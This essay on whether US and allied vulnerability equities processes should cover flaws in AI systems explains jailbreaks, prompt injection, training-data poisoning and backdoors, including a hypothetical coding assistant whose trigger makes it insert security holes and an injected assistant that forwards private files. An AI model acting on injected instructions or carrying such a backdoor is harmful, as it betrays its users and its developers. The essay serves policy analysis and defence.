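# Whether vulnerability equities processes should cover flaws in AI models and machine learning systems

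## How governments decide whether to disclose a secret flaw

A vulnerability equities process is the procedure by which a government decides what to do with a security flaw that its agencies know about and the product's vendor (the party that supplies it) does not. The government can tell the vendor, who can then repair the product for everyone who uses it, or it can keep the flaw secret and exploit it for spying, policing or war. The United States has had such a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), since 2010. Its designers had software and hardware in mind, where the vendor can usually remove a flaw by issuing a patch. Some flaws in artificial intelligence (AI) systems are ordinary software bugs, but others lie in what a model has learned, and nobody yet knows how to remove those completely.

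The process covers zero-days, which are exploitable flaws unknown to the vendor and the public. Suppose the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic spying, finds one in a popular brand of router. If the NSA reports it, the vendor issues a patch, and the hospitals, banks and government offices that own the router become safer. Foreign targets that own the router become safer too, and the NSA loses a way into their networks. If the NSA stays silent, it keeps that access, but every owner of the router remains exposed to anyone else who finds the same flaw or steals the NSA's knowledge of it. Officials call an agency's stake in such a decision an equity.

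Secret flaws enabled the sabotage of Iran's nuclear program, an operation most accounts attribute to American and Israeli intelligence. They also enabled the WannaCry ransomware, which crippled computers in more than 150 countries and disrupted Britain's National Health Service (The Washington Times, 2017). Its makers exploited flaws in Microsoft products that the NSA had kept to itself until someone leaked them online. Microsoft had issued a patch about two months before the attack, but many owners had not installed it.

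Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, made the government's case in a statement reproduced by Sauter (2017) in *Document*. Joyce called immediate disclosure of every flaw "tantamount to unilateral disarmament", because criminals and hostile states would keep finding and using flaws of their own. He added that the United States cannot see which flaws its adversaries have found, so its disclosures are unlikely to cover the ones they exploit. But he also rejected keeping every flaw secret, which he said many nations do. He said he knew of no nation that discloses every flaw it discovers.

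### From a classified policy to a public charter

The process took effect on 16 February 2010 as a classified policy. The U.S. government (2015) released the document to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group that had sued for it. According to the document, the government had until then lacked a common policy for handling such flaws. The new policy covered flaws that agencies or their contractors discovered, as well as those that companies or foreign allies passed on.

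For several years, the agencies largely ignored the process. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, recalls in Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA was reviewing the flaws it held. Those reviews did not reach the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. The public learned of the process in 2014 because of Heartbleed, a severe flaw in an encryption library that many websites depended on. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known of Heartbleed for at least two years and exploited it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied this and, to support its denial, revealed that a formal process existed and favored disclosure.

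That preference for disclosure had then been government policy for only a few months. Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, dates it in *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* to January 2014, when President Obama made disclosure the default and required any agency that wanted to keep a zero-day secret to argue for it. Healey doubted that agencies had followed the policy. With a class of graduate students, he concluded that the NSA should almost certainly have told Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet about flaws in their network equipment that a 2016 leak of NSA tools revealed. He reached the same conclusion about the flaw that the FBI used that year to open the iPhone of the San Bernardino gunman. The group relied on interviews and public statements, so its conclusions are informed but carry less weight than an audit's would.

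The *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, a charter the White House published on 15 November 2017, sets out the current U.S. rules. Its stated priority is the public's interest in cybersecurity, and it makes disclosure the norm unless an agency can show an overriding interest in using the flaw. The 2010 version put more weight on the government's own interests, according to Zero Day. The charter is executive policy, not law, so a president can rewrite it without Congress.

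### The route of a flaw through the process

A flaw qualifies only if it is newly discovered and not publicly known, and the charter exempts some categories, such as flaws obtained under a non-disclosure agreement. An agency that finds a qualifying flaw sends the process's executive secretariat a description of the flaw, a list of affected products, and a recommendation either to disclose it or to restrict it, which means keeping knowledge of it within the government and its partners. The NSA is the secretariat, although it is also one of the agencies with the most to gain from keeping flaws secret.

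The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which then have five business days to say whether they have an equity in the flaw and whether they agree with the recommendation. If an agency objects, experts from the two sides and the secretariat hold talks within seven business days to seek a consensus. If the talks fail, the case goes to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly, or sooner if a case is urgent. The board votes if its members cannot agree, and an agency that loses the vote can appeal to the National Security Council.

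If the government decides to disclose a flaw, it gives the vendor the information within seven business days where possible. When disclosure is recommended and no one objects, the time limits add up to 13 business days from submission to the vendor's first warning. A contested case can take weeks longer.

Ten departments and agencies have seats on the board:

- the Office of Management and Budget
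- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence
- the Treasury
- the State Department
- the Justice Department, which includes the FBI
- the Department of Homeland Security
- the Department of Energy
- the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA and US Cyber Command
- the Department of Commerce
- the Central Intelligence Agency

Other agencies can join a discussion if they show an equity in the flaw. In his 2017 statement, Joyce sorted the interests represented into four groups: defense of networks; intelligence, law enforcement and military operations; commerce; and relations with international partners. No one from outside the government has a seat, including vendors, and civil-liberties groups criticized this when they first saw the 2010 rules. The Commerce Department's seat is somewhat relevant to AI because the department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation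 (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government.

The board has options between full disclosure and full secrecy. It can advise selected organizations on how to protect themselves without describing the flaw. For the router, it might recommend switching off remote administration. It can let agencies exploit the flaw only in limited ways. It can warn other US agencies and allied governments through classified channels. It can also inform the vendor by "indirect means", but Zero Day points out that the policy doesn't explain this phrase.

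The board reconsiders each restricted flaw every year until it decides to disclose the flaw, the flaw becomes public, or someone fixes it. If criminals or foreign adversaries turn out to be exploiting the flaw, the agencies have one business day to decide whether to disclose it, according to Zero Day.

### What the published figures show

Congress has written only one part of the process into law, a duty to report on it. Under the U.S. Code, the Director of National Intelligence must give the congressional intelligence committees a classified report each year with the number of flaws that agencies submitted, the number they disclosed and the number they excluded from review. An unclassified appendix must state how many flaws the government disclosed and how many of those it knows vendors have patched. A 2022 amendment also requires the Director to publish the appendix.

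The latest public appendix, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, is three paragraphs long. According to the appendix, the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, of which 29 were new submissions and 10 were reconsidered cases from earlier years. The number that vendors later patched is unknown because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information. When Joyce released the charter in 2017, he predicted that annual reports would disprove talk of "massive stockpiles", but the first public number came about seven years later.

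The number of disclosures doesn't show what share of flaws the government disclosed, because the total number reviewed is missing. Officials used to say that the process led to disclosure in more than 90 percent of cases. If that share still held in 2023, 39 disclosures would mean that the board kept no more than four flaws secret. The appendix doesn't provide enough information to check this, and the percentage never included flaws that agencies had excluded from review. It also gives equal weight to a flaw in an obscure program and one in software that runs on a billion phones.

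Each of the ten reconsidered flaws had gone through review at least once before, and the agencies had presumably decided to keep it. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who once worked on vulnerability strategy at Microsoft, told Zero Day that in every earlier round the members must have judged that the risk had not grown enough to justify giving the flaw up. How long the agencies held the flaws is not public. The nearest evidence is a 2017 study by RAND, a research institute, of one collection of zero-days that a private seller had made available to the government. Those flaws generally lasted seven years or more before someone reported them or a new version of the product happened to remove them.

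These long lives support Joyce's argument that other parties rarely find the same holes. Testing it directly would require the collision rate, the likelihood that someone else discovers a given flaw in the same period. The government could estimate this rate from its own files, since it knows which of its secret flaws later became known to others, but it has published no estimate. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who made the 2023 appendix public, told Zero Day that other information is missing too, including how many decisions are unanimous and how often the agencies that attack networks outvote those that defend them. Moussouris doubted that the board can gauge risk well. In her experience, even Microsoft struggled to learn how many other companies had built a vulnerable piece of its code into medical devices or banking machines.

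### What happens after disclosure

When the government tells a vendor about a flaw, it does what private researchers routinely do through coordinated disclosure, which is the private reporting of a flaw to those who can fix it, with publication after an agreed time. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sets out the steps for vendors in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with the NSA and Japanese, Dutch and British agencies. The vendor publishes a policy on how to report flaws and promises not to sue researchers who follow it. When a report arrives, the vendor acknowledges it within a few days, judges how severe the flaw is and develops a patch, which removes the flaw, or a mitigation, such as a change of settings, which only makes the flaw harder to exploit or less harmful. The vendor then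 publishes an advisory so that customers know to act.

The parties keep the flaw under embargo until publication. The guide warns that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, because malicious actors may discover the flaw independently and each additional person who knows of it makes a leak more likely. The same reasoning applies to a flaw that an intelligence agency keeps secret for years. The NSA (2026) co-authored and announced the guide.

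The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system gives publicly disclosed flaws standard identifiers. Each identifier consists of a year and a serial number and points to a record of one flaw. The CVE Program began in 1999 and by 2024 had more than 400 numbering authorities in 40 countries, many of them vendors that issue identifiers for their own products. US agencies depend on these records to decide what they must patch. A flaw that the Equities Review Board restricts has no public record, so defenders cannot look for it. The system is under strain. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) describes a surge in the number of CVEs and a CISA plan to improve the data, which outside experts received with skepticism.

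CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Equities Process* shows that the VEP covers only a small part of this sequence. CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates disclosures, describes a flaw's state by six facts: whether the vendor knows of it, whether a fix exists, whether users have installed the fix, whether the public knows of the flaw, whether a working exploit is public, and whether attacks have occurred. A fix cannot exist before the vendor knows of the flaw, and users cannot install a fix that does not exist, so the first three facts allow only four combinations. The other three allow eight, for a total of 32 possible states.

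A flaw is eligible for the VEP in two of the 32 states, those in which the first five answers are all no. It remains useful to an attacker in the 24 states in which users have not installed a fix. The board's decision changes only whether the vendor knows about the flaw. The process does not govern what the vendor does next, which helps to explain why the government could not say how many of its 39 disclosures led to patches. If nobody can fully fix a product, a flaw in it may stay in one of those 24 states indefinitely, even after disclosure.

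Deadlines in coordinated disclosure are shrinking because of AI. Under its *90+30 policy*, Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for zero-days, gives a vendor 90 days to issue a patch, then waits 30 more days before publishing details. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor has seven days instead of 90. On 13 November 2026 the team announced a new policy because it judged that this timetable no longer gets flaws repaired fast enough. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that language models help attackers find flaws faster and can work out an exploit from a patch almost as soon as it appears. Her team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. Three days later, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, cut its own 90-day window to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure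 policy timelines*, 2026).

Silvanovich also reports a greater risk that several parties, some of them malicious, will discover the same bug. If she is right, the collision rate is rising, and Joyce's argument for keeping flaws is weaker than it was in 2017.

### Flaws that AI finds and flaws in AI

AI-assisted bug hunting has already prompted calls to change the VEP. *After the Flood* (Daniel and Healey, 2026) argues that the United States must change how it keeps flaws for offensive use because AI will soon discover vulnerabilities in much larger numbers. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) confirms that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. The problem is the number of flaws in ordinary software and the speed at which they are found and exploited, and it would exist even if AI models had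 no weaknesses of their own.

Flaws found with AI are easily confused with flaws in AI. Johnson (2026), in *Researchers use AI to find widespread software decoder flaw*, reports a September 2026 case in which researchers at the security firm Hacktron used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to find a bug in image-decoding software. The bug exposed Meta's main products and an OpenAI software repository. Although AI helped to find it and an AI company was among those at risk, the flaw was in the decoder rather than in an AI system, and a patch removed it. An AI flaw is an exploitable weakness in a model, its training data, its safeguards or the software and hardware that run it. A person can discover one without AI tools by typing an odd request into a chatbot.

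A large language model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, a computer feeds the network enormous quantities of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network predicts the next fragment of text more accurately. Further training on examples and ratings turns the model into an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks. Programmers write the code that runs the training, but they don't write the resulting behavior, so when a model behaves incorrectly, there is usually no faulty line of code to correct.

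Developers add safeguards in layers. They train the model to refuse certain requests, such as for help making weapons. Many also run separate filters that check the model's inputs and outputs, and they watch accounts for signs of abuse. All of these safeguards work by recognizing patterns, so they make bad outcomes less frequent but cannot rule them out.

Developers then release the model in one of two main ways. A hosted model runs on the developer's or a cloud provider's servers, and users reach it over the internet, so the developer can change it for everyone at once. An open-weight model has files that anyone can download and keep. Its developer can publish a better version but cannot recall existing copies, and anyone with a copy can remove its safeguards. Either kind can also serve as an agent, meaning other software lets it browse websites, read email or run programs for a user.

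Infrastructure flaws are the AI flaws most like those the VEP usually handles. They are conventional bugs in the software or hardware that developers use to train, store or serve models. For example, a mistake in a server program might let an outsider run commands on the machine that holds a company's weights, and an ordinary patch would fix it.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its developer trained it to refuse. It may be role-play, a disguised request or a string of apparent nonsense. Some jailbreaks work for only one question, but a universal jailbreak works across many different requests, which makes it far more valuable to criminals and more worrying to developers.

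In prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. An attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against the interests of its user or operator. For example, an assistant summarizing a mailbox might read a message that tells it to forward private files to a stranger. The attack works because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart.

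Poisoning happens before anyone uses the model. The attacker tampers with training data to change how the finished model behaves, for example by planting documents on websites where developers collect text. The damage ends up in the model's weights, so deleting the documents after training does not undo it.

A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a particular phrase. It can be planted through poisoning, or directly by an insider with access to the weights. A coding assistant with a backdoor might write sound code for every customer until the trigger appears in a request, and then insert a security hole. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because a tester would have to find the trigger by chance.

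## What the charter counts as a vulnerability

An AI flaw can enter the VEP only if it fits the charter's definition of a vulnerability. The charter, which the White House published five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, has no provision for AI, so an agency that finds a flaw in a model has to apply the general definition. If the agency decides that the flaw does not fit, the Equities Review Board never considers it, and the agency can keep it secret without justifying that choice to the board's other members.

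Suppose an NSA analyst finds a universal jailbreak for a popular hosted model. It works even on requests for help with weapons, and the analyst has no reason to think anyone else knows about it. The NSA must submit the jailbreak to the equities process if it meets the charter's definition of a vulnerability, is newly discovered, is not publicly known, affects a product the process covers, and falls under none of the charter's exclusions.

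### A weakness in an information system

The charter defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system or its components that could be exploited or could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. Its examples of components include security procedures, hardware design and internal controls. Confidentiality means only authorized people can read the information, integrity means nobody has improperly altered it, and availability means users can reach it when they need it.

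Some AI flaws clearly affect one of these. A prompt injection that makes an assistant forward private files breaches confidentiality, and a poisoned model that falsifies the records it processes damages integrity. The analyst's jailbreak is harder to classify. The model has produced text that its developer wanted it to withhold, but no customer's files have leaked, no stored data has changed and the service still runs. Developers collect much of their training text from public websites, which weakens the case for calling the dangerous knowledge in the weights confidential.

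The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) dealt with the same difficulty in its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. For models that generate text or images, it sorts attacks by the attacker's goal. Three of the goals correspond roughly to the traditional ones: disrupting availability, violating integrity and compromising privacy. NIST added a fourth, misuse, for attacks that get around the owner's restrictions on how a system is used, such as a jailbreak that produces weapons advice. It probably did so because the traditional three did not cover such cases well.

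A lawyer arguing that the process covers jailbreaks would rely on the word "or" in the charter's definition. Read literally, the definition includes any weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not it affects information. The objection is that somebody could exploit almost every feature of a computer, so this reading makes the words about confidentiality, integrity and availability nearly redundant. They would add only faults that damage information by accident, with no attacker involved, but the VEP deals with zero-days, which are exploitable by definition. The agencies settle the question themselves, and a court is unlikely to rule on it because the charter is executive policy and the cases are secret.

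Other definitions in this field are narrower. Willcockson's *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process* uses one that places the weakness in "computational logic (e.g., code)" and describes patching mainly as changing code. That definition easily covers a bug in a server program but fits a model's weights poorly, since they contain no faulty line to correct. The charter's definition doesn't mention code, so its text gives an agency no reason to adopt that limit. Still, Willcockson's wording reflects what most people in the field have meant by a vulnerability, and an official who learned the subject that way may never think of submitting a jailbreak.

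### New to the government and unknown to the vendor

The charter counts a zero-day as "newly discovered" if the government has found it since the process took effect in 2010. Almost any AI flaw meets this condition, because today's language models were all built after that.

A flaw counts as publicly known if anyone has published the details or if the vendor is aware of it, even if the vendor has told nobody. With conventional software, an agency can usually buy a copy of the product and test an exploit in its own laboratory. The analyst with the jailbreak can't do this, because every attempt goes to the developer's servers, where the developer may record it and screen it for abuse. A developer that records the attempt has a copy of the jailbreak, perhaps among many millions of ordinary conversations, but it is debatable whether the developer is therefore "aware" of the flaw. The more sensible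 reading is that someone at the company, or at least a monitoring system, must have recognized the input as an attack. If having the record were enough, hardly any jailbreak of a hosted model could qualify. Even on the more sensible reading, the NSA would rarely know for certain that the developer hadn't noticed. This problem doesn't arise with an open-weight model, because the analyst can run it on a machine that the developer cannot see.

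It may also be unclear who the vendor is. A bank's customer-service assistant might use one company's model inside a second company's software on a third company's servers. If the model's developer knows of a flaw, that flaw counts as publicly known in the model, even if the software company, which is best placed to protect the bank, doesn't know about it. An agency could get around this by treating the assistant's use of the model as a separate flaw in a separate product, which the charter neither requires nor forbids.

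Whether a flaw goes through an equities process can also depend on how the government learns of it. If CAISI tests a model with the developer's cooperation and reports a jailbreak to the company, the company knows about the flaw and the government has nothing left to decide under the VEP. Britain has an explicit rule for flaws that outsiders report. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the defensive arm of the spy agency GCHQ, told Townsend, a journalist at SecurityWeek, that anything reported to it "is exempt from the equities process and will be disclosed". That would include a chatbot flaw reported by a researcher.

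### Whether a model is a product

The U.S. government says the charter concerns vulnerabilities in "information systems and technologies", and the charter's stated aims include protecting critical infrastructure and the U.S. economy. A commercial model that thousands of companies depend on fits both this description and these aims. A model that a foreign army built for its own use also fits the description, but reporting a flaw in it would make few Americans safer.

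The model is only one part of what a customer uses. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the algorithm, the mathematical procedure for training, from the trained model that results, and both from the complete system, which also includes the parts that collect and process data and the tools that monitor the model in operation. A flaw can enter through any of these parts. An attacker could tamper with the data that a company uses to check its model's performance, so that a model that works well seems to be getting worse and the company wastes money retraining it.

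Spring and colleagues consider a trained model "fairly clearly a product", to which the CVE Program could assign an identifier. Their paper leaves out bias and unfairness, which engineers need to guard against but security specialists do not usually treat as security problems. A hiring model that marks down women has a serious defect, but that defect is not a vulnerability. The model would have a vulnerability if an outsider could make it mark down a chosen applicant by hiding a phrase in the application.

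### Misuse of features and insecurity by design

The charter exempts several kinds of finding from evaluation even if they meet the definition. Agencies do not evaluate poorly configured devices, the misuse of available features to make a device operate in a non-standard way, or the discovery that a device or system has no inherent security features by design.

These exclusions make sense for the equipment that the charter's drafters knew. Many older industrial controllers execute any command they receive without requiring a password. The manufacturer already knows this, so an agency that notices it has no secret to disclose or restrict. Without the exclusions, agencies could fill the board's monthly meetings with reviews of behavior that product manuals already describe.

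If the analyst's jailbreak were excluded as an unusual use of a chatbot's main feature, which is responding to whatever the user types, much of what the VEP handles would be excluded too. An attacker who breaks into a website by typing database commands into its search box is also using an available feature. Security specialists call this a vulnerability because the designer meant the box to accept only search terms, and the attacker got past that limit. A jailbreak likewise gets past a limit, which the developer set by training the model to refuse certain requests. The exclusion fits better where the developer set no limit, as when a user persuades a model to write an insult and the model has no rule against writing them.

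The exclusion for systems with no inherent security features applies to few commercial models, because most have safeguards, and a weak safeguard is still a security feature. It would apply to a model released without any training to refuse requests. The exclusion covers systems as well as devices, and a hosted model and its filters form one system, so the filters can count as "inherent" security features, though a lawyer might argue that they don't because they run alongside the model.

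Prompt injection is harder to classify. Models can't reliably separate instructions from other text, which looks very much like a missing security feature. Whether the exclusion applies depends on what "by design" means. If it means that the vendor deliberately left the feature out, the exclusion doesn't apply, because developers would add the separation if they knew how. If it means only that the gap results from how the product works, the exclusion applies. The neighboring exclusion for poor configuration favors the first reading, because it concerns people who choose to give up security for convenience. The feature also isn't entirely missing, since developers have had partial success training models to resist injected instructions.

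### The British and Canadian rules

Britain's process excludes software that is vulnerable by design. This exclusion appears broader than the American one, which depends on a lack of security features. Under the American rule, a product with even one weak security feature stays in the process. A product with many security features can still be vulnerable because of its basic design, and a language model is a likely example. On its broadest reading, the British exclusion could remove prompt injection and most jailbreaks from review. The two exclusions would differ less if GCHQ applied the British one only to vendors that knowingly chose an insecure design.

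It therefore matters who applies the exclusion. According to SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process*, the head of the NCSC normally makes the final decision in Britain, while the NSA runs the secretariat in the United States. An official whose job is defense has less reason to stretch an exclusion to keep a useful flaw, although the NCSC is part of GCHQ and its head can refer exceptional cases upward.

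Britain also has an outside watchdog for its process, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO). IPCO's *The Equities Process* says the office first oversaw the process at GCHQ's request and has done so under formal regulations since 8 December 2022. GCHQ may keep a flaw secret only if there is a clear and overriding benefit to national security. A commissioner could in principle ask why GCHQ had classed a particular AI flaw as vulnerable by design and so never applied that test. SecurityWeek doubted in 2018 that the oversight would have much effect, because the law forbids the office to jeopardize intelligence operations.

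Canada's rules would exclude some AI flaws for a different reason. The framework of CSE, Canada's electronic spy agency, defines a vulnerability as a weakness in the design, implementation, operation or management of a system "that allows an unauthorized user to access the system" and thereby affects information. The definition covers design weaknesses, and the framework has no exemption for products that are insecure by design. But the person who jailbreaks a hosted model is usually a paying customer, and so an authorized user making an unauthorized request, which the Canadian wording seems to leave out. Prompt injection may or may not qualify, since the attacker has no account on the victim's assistant but does influence what it does. The US charter has no such condition about users, so the analyst's jailbreak is more likely to be reviewed in the United States than in Canada.

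### A broad and a narrow reading

These arguments over single phrases come from two views of what a model is. On the broad reading, a model is software, made of files that run on computers, and companies sell it and customers rely on it. The training that makes it refuse dangerous requests and the filters around it are internal controls, which the charter names among a system's components. A jailbreak defeats those controls, so it reveals a weakness in them.

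The main objection to the broad reading is that it has no obvious limit. A model's safeguards will always fail some of the time. If every failure counts as a vulnerability, a single model contains more of them than agencies could review, and no one could say when the model was secure. In conventional security, a vulnerability lets someone violate a security policy, a rule about who may do what. Spring and colleagues point out that researchers who attack machine learning systems usually specify the attacker's abilities and goals, which fall far short of such a policy. Published rules on what a model should refuse give an agency a partial standard for judging a jailbreak, but these rules tend to rely on words such as "harmful", which reasonable people interpret differently.

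On the narrow reading, a jailbroken model is working as built, because it predicts the next words just as it does when it refuses. The developer may not want the result, but that doesn't make it a vulnerability. RAND lent this view some support in 2026 when it described certain AI weaknesses as structural, which suggests that they come from how the systems work and not from a mistake in one product.

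Contrary to the narrow reading, the charter doesn't require a malfunction. It lists hardware design among its examples, and a badly designed chip also works as built. The cryptographic algorithm MD5 is a close precedent. It computes a short fingerprint of a file so that a recipient can check that nobody has altered it. Researchers learned to construct two different files with the same fingerprint. Every correct implementation of MD5 has this weakness because it is in the design of the algorithm. The CVE Program still assigned the weakness an identifier, CVE-2004-2761.

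The broad reading fits the charter's text better, at least where someone has found a way past a control that the developer put in place. The objection about numbers is still serious, but it applies to the assumption that every successful prompt is a separate vulnerability. An agency can accept that models have vulnerabilities without making that assumption.

### Known classes and unknown instances

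If the vulnerability is a language model's general susceptibility to jailbreaks, every vendor already knows about it, so no jailbreak can enter the VEP. If it is the particular input that jailbreaks the model, each new input is a zero-day.

In conventional security, Spring and colleagues distinguish three levels at which people identify a flaw. A category is a general type of mistake, such as the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data to a region of memory than that region can hold. A vulnerability in a product is one such mistake in particular versions of one program, and CVE identifiers mostly belong to this level. An instance is a specific computer that runs the affected version. Programmers have known about buffer overflows for decades, but nobody argues that a new one in a web browser is therefore publicly known, because the browser's vendor can't locate the mistake just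 by knowing the category.

By this analogy, the analyst's jailbreak is unknown. The developer knows that jailbreaks exist but doesn't know this one, and it can block an input it has never seen only by improving its defenses in general.

The analogy is weaker when it comes to counting flaws. Two buffer overflows in a browser are separate mistakes that need separate patches, but two jailbreaks of a model may exploit the same underlying weakness. The 2020 CVE rules that Spring and colleagues describe address a similar problem by assigning a flaw its own identifier only if vendors can fix it independently of other flaws. Applied to jailbreaks, this rule makes the count depend on the fix. If the developer can stop one jailbreak with a new filter but must stop the other by different means, there are two flaws. If only retraining the whole model would help, and it would help against both, there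 is one flaw, which the developer has probably known about for years.

Officials could apply a simpler test that serves the same purpose, which is whether the report would let the vendor do anything it couldn't do already. The VEP exists to decide whether to tell the vendor something, and there is little to decide if the vendor would learn nothing. A universal jailbreak that gets past all of a developer's current filters would pass the test, because the developer could study it and adjust the filters. Another rewording of a familiar role-play trick would fail, as would the general observation that assistants are open to prompt injection. But a report that a particular email assistant can leak its owner's contacts would pass, because its maker could withdraw the permission that makes the leak possible. A backdoor is the clearest case, because vendors already know that backdoors are possible,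 but that doesn't help them find the trigger in their own model.

The test works less well for a jailbreak that succeeds against models from several companies. If one company knows of it, the charter's wording doesn't settle whether the flaw is publicly known for the others. The 2020 CVE rules partly answer this question for communication protocols, the shared standards that let products exchange data. A flaw in a protocol gets a single identifier only if there is no secure way to use the protocol. Otherwise, each affected product gets its own. Companies train their models separately and would have to adjust them separately, which is a reason to treat the jailbreak as several flaws, one for each company. The government would then have to submit the flaw for each company that doesn't know of it.

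Changes in how people use a model can also make known weaknesses dangerous. Householder, a co-author of the 2020 paper, has argued that buildings had no airplane-related vulnerabilities before the invention of the airplane. Similarly, stickers that make an image-recognition model misread a stop sign were harmless until cars began to use such models to steer. Language models' tendency to obey text they read was a curiosity while they could only write replies, but it became a security problem once companies connected them to mailboxes and payment systems. An agency that discovers such a connection has found something new, even if every part of the attack has already been published, so it is sensible to treat the connected product as what has the flaw.

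### Identifiers for flaws in machine learning

The CVE Program catalogs flaws so that defenders can deal with them. This purpose differs from the VEP's, but the program has also had to decide in public what counts as a flaw. Its decisions affect which flaws federal agencies must patch. The patching rules refer to "known" vulnerabilities, and Spring and colleagues note that officials usually take this to mean those listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which accepts only flaws with CVE identifiers.

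Their paper is a thought experiment about what would happen if the program gave identifiers to flaws in machine learning itself. Bugs in the surrounding software could already receive them, such as CVE-2018-10055, a memory error in TensorFlow, a library for building models. The open question was what to do about trained models and the algorithms that produce them.

They found that the program's written rules already allowed it. The rules didn't strictly define a vulnerability. If a product's owner considered an issue a vulnerability, it was one. If a numbering authority judged that an issue violated the product's security policy, it should normally treat the issue as a vulnerability. If a report only described some negative impact, the authority could choose to do the same. The first rule would give AI developers a great deal of influence, because a jailbreak would count as a vulnerability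 if the model's developer called it one. The VEP has no equivalent rule and could hardly have one, since the vendor doesn't know about the flaw when the agencies classify it.

The CVE Program has since rewritten its rules. The version adopted in 2024 defines a vulnerability in terms of weaknesses in a product that attackers can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. It also bars numbering authorities from deciding a case solely on the type of technology, and lists AI and machine learning as examples. A flaw in a model can therefore qualify, but someone still has to show a product, a weakness and a harm. For jailbreaks, harm to information is hard to show, as it is under the charter.

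Flaws in algorithms are the hardest for either system to handle. Spring and colleagues use as their main example a flaw on which CERT/CC has published a note. It affects classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's numbers step by step to reduce its errors. An attacker can craft an input that such a classifier will put in any category the attacker chooses. CERT/CC gave the note its own internal number, and the flaw has no CVE identifier.

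An identifier for a protocol flaw at least makes it clear that the protocol's designers or standards body should repair it, but nobody owns gradient descent, a nineteenth-century mathematical technique. Researchers have proposed defenses, but others have quickly shown that most are inadequate. If the NSA discovered a new weakness of this kind, affecting every model trained in the usual way, the charter's definition might well cover it. But the process depends on whether the vendor knows about the flaw, and this one would have either no vendor or several hundred. To disclose it, the government would in effect have to publish a research paper, which would reach attackers at the same time as defenders.

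## Flaws in the software and hardware that run AI

Most flaws in the programs and chips around a model have a vendor to repair them, unlike a weakness in gradient descent. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) counts this software and hardware as part of an AI system, and warns that repairing the model itself may require expensive retraining or may not be feasible at all. A bug in a server program is rarely that hard to fix, so infrastructure flaws are the easiest kind for the VEP to handle. Some are still difficult, because the vendor can't always issue a patch and because American and foreign developers often run the same programs.

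### From the chip to the agent

Most large models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. Nvidia has almost 90 percent of the market. Programs called drivers let the rest of the computer use the GPU. An intruder who exploits a flaw at this level may be able to change a model's weights while they are in memory, or take over the whole machine.

Training libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow supply ready-made code for building models. An intruder who runs code inside one of these libraries can usually read whatever the training program can, including the training data and the unfinished weights.

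Developers save a trained model's weights in a file, and a bug in the program that opens the file can let an attacker use a malicious file to take control of the program. *Breaking AI Inference Systems* (Ventuzelo) describes such a bug in Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own machine. An attacker could have used a specially crafted model file to run code on the computer that loaded it.

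Serving software passes users' requests to the model and returns the responses. It also handles the model's weights, so an intruder who controls it can copy or alter the weights, requests and responses.

An intruder who exploits a flaw in the tools that connect an agent to other systems gains access to whatever the agent can reach, such as a company's source code. In May 2026, researchers broke into the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor at Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest whose organizers buy unknown flaws and report them to vendors. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) attributes the break-ins to overly powerful developer tools underlying the agents and misplaced trust between agents and users. Some attacks on agents also rely on prompt injection, which is not a conventional bug.

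The worst loss for the developer of a hosted model is usually the weights. A thief who has them can run the model privately, search it for further weaknesses and remove its safeguards. Suppose the board withholds a flaw in serving software for a year, and a foreign spy agency uses it to steal weights in that time. Disclosing the flaw later can lead to a patch that prevents further thefts, but the patch can't retrieve the stolen copy.

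### The Triton server flaws

Triton Inference Server is Nvidia's open-source program for running AI models. In 2025 the cloud security company Wiz found three flaws in it, described in *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, that together could let an outsider without a password take control of a server. Part of Triton keeps its working data in a block of shared memory whose name is meant to be secret. An oversized request could make the server return an error message containing that name. Triton also lets customers use their own shared memory to speed up their work, but it didn't check that the block a customer named belonged to that customer. An attacker could therefore supply the leaked name, read and overwrite Triton's internal data, and from there run programs on the server. The attacker could then steal models, intercept users' data, change the model's responses or attack other machines on the network.

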